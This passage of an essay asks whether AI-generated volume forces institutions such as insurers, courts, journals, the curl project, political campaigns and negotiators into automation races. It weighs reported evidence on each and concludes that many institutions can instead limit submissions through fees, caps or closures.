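In 2023, insurers selling through the government's HealthCare.gov website refused about 73 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of those refusals. AI now makes appealing much easier. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, the company Claimable charges $50 to prepare an appeal, and about three in four of its users reportedly get the refusal reversed. Those users probably had stronger cases than most, and the software covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. A nonprofit, Counterforce Health, offers a similar service for free.

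An expert interviewed by KQED, a public broadcaster in California, expects insurers to respond by using more AI themselves. The number of appeals alone would not force them to. If patients appealed 10 per cent of those 73 million refusals and each appeal took half an hour to review, insurers would need about 1,800 full-time reviewers in total, a substantial expense but one the industry as a whole could manage.

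Insurers cannot stop accepting appeals, because the law requires them to consider them. Governments can change the rules, and some have. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys federal and state protections. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds. But a doctor who has a minute for each case may simply accept the software's recommendation.

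The federal government is also testing AI in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Officials hope to reduce fraud and costs, but doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The government could have slowed the race, but its desire to save money may lead it to speed the race up.

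### Courts and journals

Courts around the world are receiving large numbers of AI-written filings, especially from people without lawyers, according to *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). Some of these people have good claims they could not have afforded to bring before. Others impose heavy costs on their opponents, who usually have to answer or risk losing. If one side uses software to draft 40 motions, and the opponent's lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs two hours for each reply, the opponent pays $32,000.

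Filings also take longer to check when AI has invented the cases they cite. The researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued more than 1,000 court decisions that deal with such invented material. Judges still decide cases themselves, and they have strong powers to protect their time, such as fining lawyers for false citations or barring persistent litigants from filing again without permission. Starting a civil case in a US federal court costs $405, though courts waive the fee for people who cannot pay. There is no good count yet of the extra filings AI has caused, so the evidence shows that courts are overloaded but not that judges need AI to cope.

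Academic publishing depends on unpaid reviewers. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who co-founded the preprint server arXiv, has called AI-written papers an "existential threat" to the server because moderators often cannot recognise them by skimming the text. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed review elsewhere.

Some peer reviewers now have AI write their reviews. An analysis by Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classed about 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading AI conference, ICLR 2026, as entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, but even half that share would mean that many authors waited months for a judgement they could have got from a chatbot in a minute. Much as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, thousands of busy people made this choice separately, without any decision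 by the organisers to hand reviewing to machines.

Research bodies have also limited submissions. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead scientist, after some submitted more than 40 in one round. Another AI conference, IJCAI, introduced a $100 fee for many submissions by authors who send more than one paper. Neither rule requires proof that a machine wrote the text.

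### Bug reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, with many billions of installations. A handful of trusted people, led by the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg, check reports of security flaws in it. The project used to pay a bounty for genuine flaws, so a reporter with a chatbot could send in a plausible invention at almost no cost and hope for a reward. Stenberg's talk slides describe one report in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened.

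Stenberg first tried to make reporters take responsibility. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form asking whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted they had, but after that nobody did. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying bounties.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem when curl went back to its usual reporting platform in March. Ending the bounty probably helped, but AI models were improving at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the change it caused.

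Accurate reports then arrived in greater numbers than the junk. Stenberg said in May that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the maintainers could not ignore the reports because a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it.

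Finding flaws costs far less than checking them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which scanning one large program with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast Security has a commercial interest because it sells security software, but Stenberg's estimate for reviewing a curl report is even higher, at hours to days. He lists more than two dozen other projects with the same problem, including Linux, Python and Firefox.

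In July 2026 curl refused all security reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. No emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to get help during the break. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained from the closure, but it was too early to be sure. In the first week after reopening, curl received seven reports, only one of which was a confirmed flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 8 August).

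The relief did not last. In October, the project received about ten reports a day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 24 October). If each report took four hours, handling them would have required five people working full time. Code changes written with AI also rose steeply, and the project limited each contributor to two unfinished changes at a time.

On 26 October the curl project began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90 per cent of reports in recent years concerned such flaws. He had considered dismissing the least serious ones, but reporters can appeal to the international system that catalogues software flaws, and another body would then list the flaw anyway. The new rule gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before a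 fix is released, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

The new rule was tested on 5 November, when an automated Anthropic service that curl had joined sent 45 claimed flaws at once (Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested repair would have created the flaw it described. People had to catch that mistake, and Stenberg found that most of the repairs still needed human work.

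Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week* for 21 November that over 200 people had contributed code to curl so far that year, more than in any earlier year, and that many had used AI. The project received eight reports that week, none of which described a real flaw. The maintainers use AI tools to look for mistakes in their code, but they still decide themselves what counts as a flaw.

curl only partly fits the test for lock-in. Since the bounty ended, most reporters have been helping the project, if clumsily, so they are not opponents in the way that spammers are. The overload comes from another contest. Attackers can use the same AI to find the same flaws, and that prevents the maintainers from closing the entrance for good.

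### Persuading voters

AI can now persuade people better than experts can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result suggests that a campaign relying on people alone would be at a disadvantage whenever voters agree to talk.

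Covert AI persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

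Even the larger effect might not decide an election. If one campaign's AI persuaded 5 per cent of voters to have such a conversation, and each moved by 21 points, average opinion would shift by about 1 point. That could matter in a close race, but only if the change lasted until polling day and affected how people voted. Few voters may want to talk politics with a machine, whereas people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. If both campaigns used AI, much of the effect might cancel out.

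A campaign can also work on getting supporters to vote, or find a better candidate, instead of answering each of its rival's conversations. Gatekeepers can restrict some uses of AI, as the US communications regulator did in 2024 when it ruled that callers need a person's consent before phoning with an AI-generated voice. Pressure to automate is more likely to build in fundraising, because a campaign that kept human canvassers would need nearly three times as many to match an AI's results. No study has yet followed rival campaigns long enough to show whether the one that keeps human canvassers loses.

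### Bargaining through agents

When AI agents bargain for people, the person with the weaker agent tends to get a worse deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models act as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable offers.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with real belongings in a small market among 69 of its employees. Their Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees with the stronger model got better results, but those with the weaker one did not seem to notice. People who don't notice a disadvantage have no reason to buy a better agent, so the race may start later than the payoffs suggest. The employees were also colleagues trading small items, so they had less reason to bargain hard than a landlord or a car dealer.

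These experiments compare good agents with worse ones, so they provide little evidence about people who bargain without an agent. Those people can usually take an evening to think, ask for other offers or walk away. Retailers can also avoid haggling by setting one price for everyone.

Large companies have a stronger reason to automate because they have more negotiations to handle. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a trial in which software negotiated for Walmart with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64 per cent of them. Walmart has too many small suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each. Each supplier had only one negotiation, so its staff could handle it themselves.

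### Strategy and the fear of falling behind

Pressure to automate military command and business strategy is based mostly on forecasts. Lohn argues that leaders may delegate such decisions to AI because they fear a rival will gain by doing so, whether or not the rival actually gains. No one has documented a company or an army that lost because its leaders made strategic decisions themselves while a rival's AI made them faster.

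Faster decisions often save little time. If a company takes ten days to approve a new product and 290 days to build and test it, an instant decision shortens the process by about 3 per cent, but a bad decision could waste all 290 days. An army that needs two months to move its forces also gains little from choosing their destination in a second, although decisions within a battle can be far more urgent.

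If AI also made building and testing much faster, the ten days would matter more. A company that could produce something new every two weeks would spend most of its time waiting for approval. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly AI speeds up the rest of the organisation, and Kapoor and colleagues expect that to take a long time.

The fear of being too slow is also hard to disprove. A chief executive may credit speed for a success after handing strategy to AI, or blame delay for a failure after refusing to, although either result could have had other causes. Leaders could learn more by comparing their companies' fast and slow decisions and checking how often the delay did any harm.

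### Volume, reaction time or neither

| Domain | Pressure on people | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Job applications** | Volume | Software does much of the sorting; people still make many hiring decisions |
| **Insurance appeals** | Volume, though staff could probably cope | Both sides use AI; some rules require a person to approve refusals |
| **Courts** | Volume | Overloaded staff; judges still decide |
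| **Papers and reviews** | Volume | Some reviewers hand their work to AI; new caps and fees |
| **Bug reports** | Volume | Overwhelmed volunteers, partly protected by new rules |
| **Persuasion, bargaining, strategy** | Neither yet shown to force automation | AI performs well in some experiments |

Reaction time could still matter in parts of these domains. A bot can buy a concert ticket before a fan finishes typing her name, and an AI agent might do the same with an underpriced flat. Sellers can remove the advantage of being first by collecting requests for a day and drawing the winners at random, just as a batch auction does at an exchange.

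### Institutions that own the entrance

Unlike an email provider, many slow institutions can protect themselves by refusing new submissions, charging for them or requiring people to appear in person. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 after a flood of AI-written stories. A $1 deposit, refunded to anyone who attends an interview, would tie up only $10 for a person who applies for ten jobs, but $500 for someone whose software applies for 500. Requiring applicants to attend in person would also limit how many applications each could pursue, however good their software is.

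On this view, the pessimists have mistaken writing becoming easier for the start of an arms race. The effort of writing used to limit how many submissions institutions received, usually without their planning it. Once AI removed that effort, they needed another limit. Several found one within a year or two, and not all of them had to have machines read the submissions.

The new limits have drawbacks. Fees deter people with little money, and face-to-face interviews exclude those who live far away or cannot travel. Relying on reputation makes it harder to get a first job. An employer also cannot interview 291 people in person, so it still needs a way to choose the ten it will meet. A machine may make that choice unless the employer limits applications or draws lots.

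An institution can turn people away more freely when doing so causes less harm. An employer that ignores 200 applicants can still fill the job, and a magazine can publish a full issue without reading every story. But a court that refuses a genuine claim denies someone justice, and an insurer that ignores an appeal may leave a patient untreated. If curl's maintainers decline to read a report of a real flaw, an attacker can still find that flaw.
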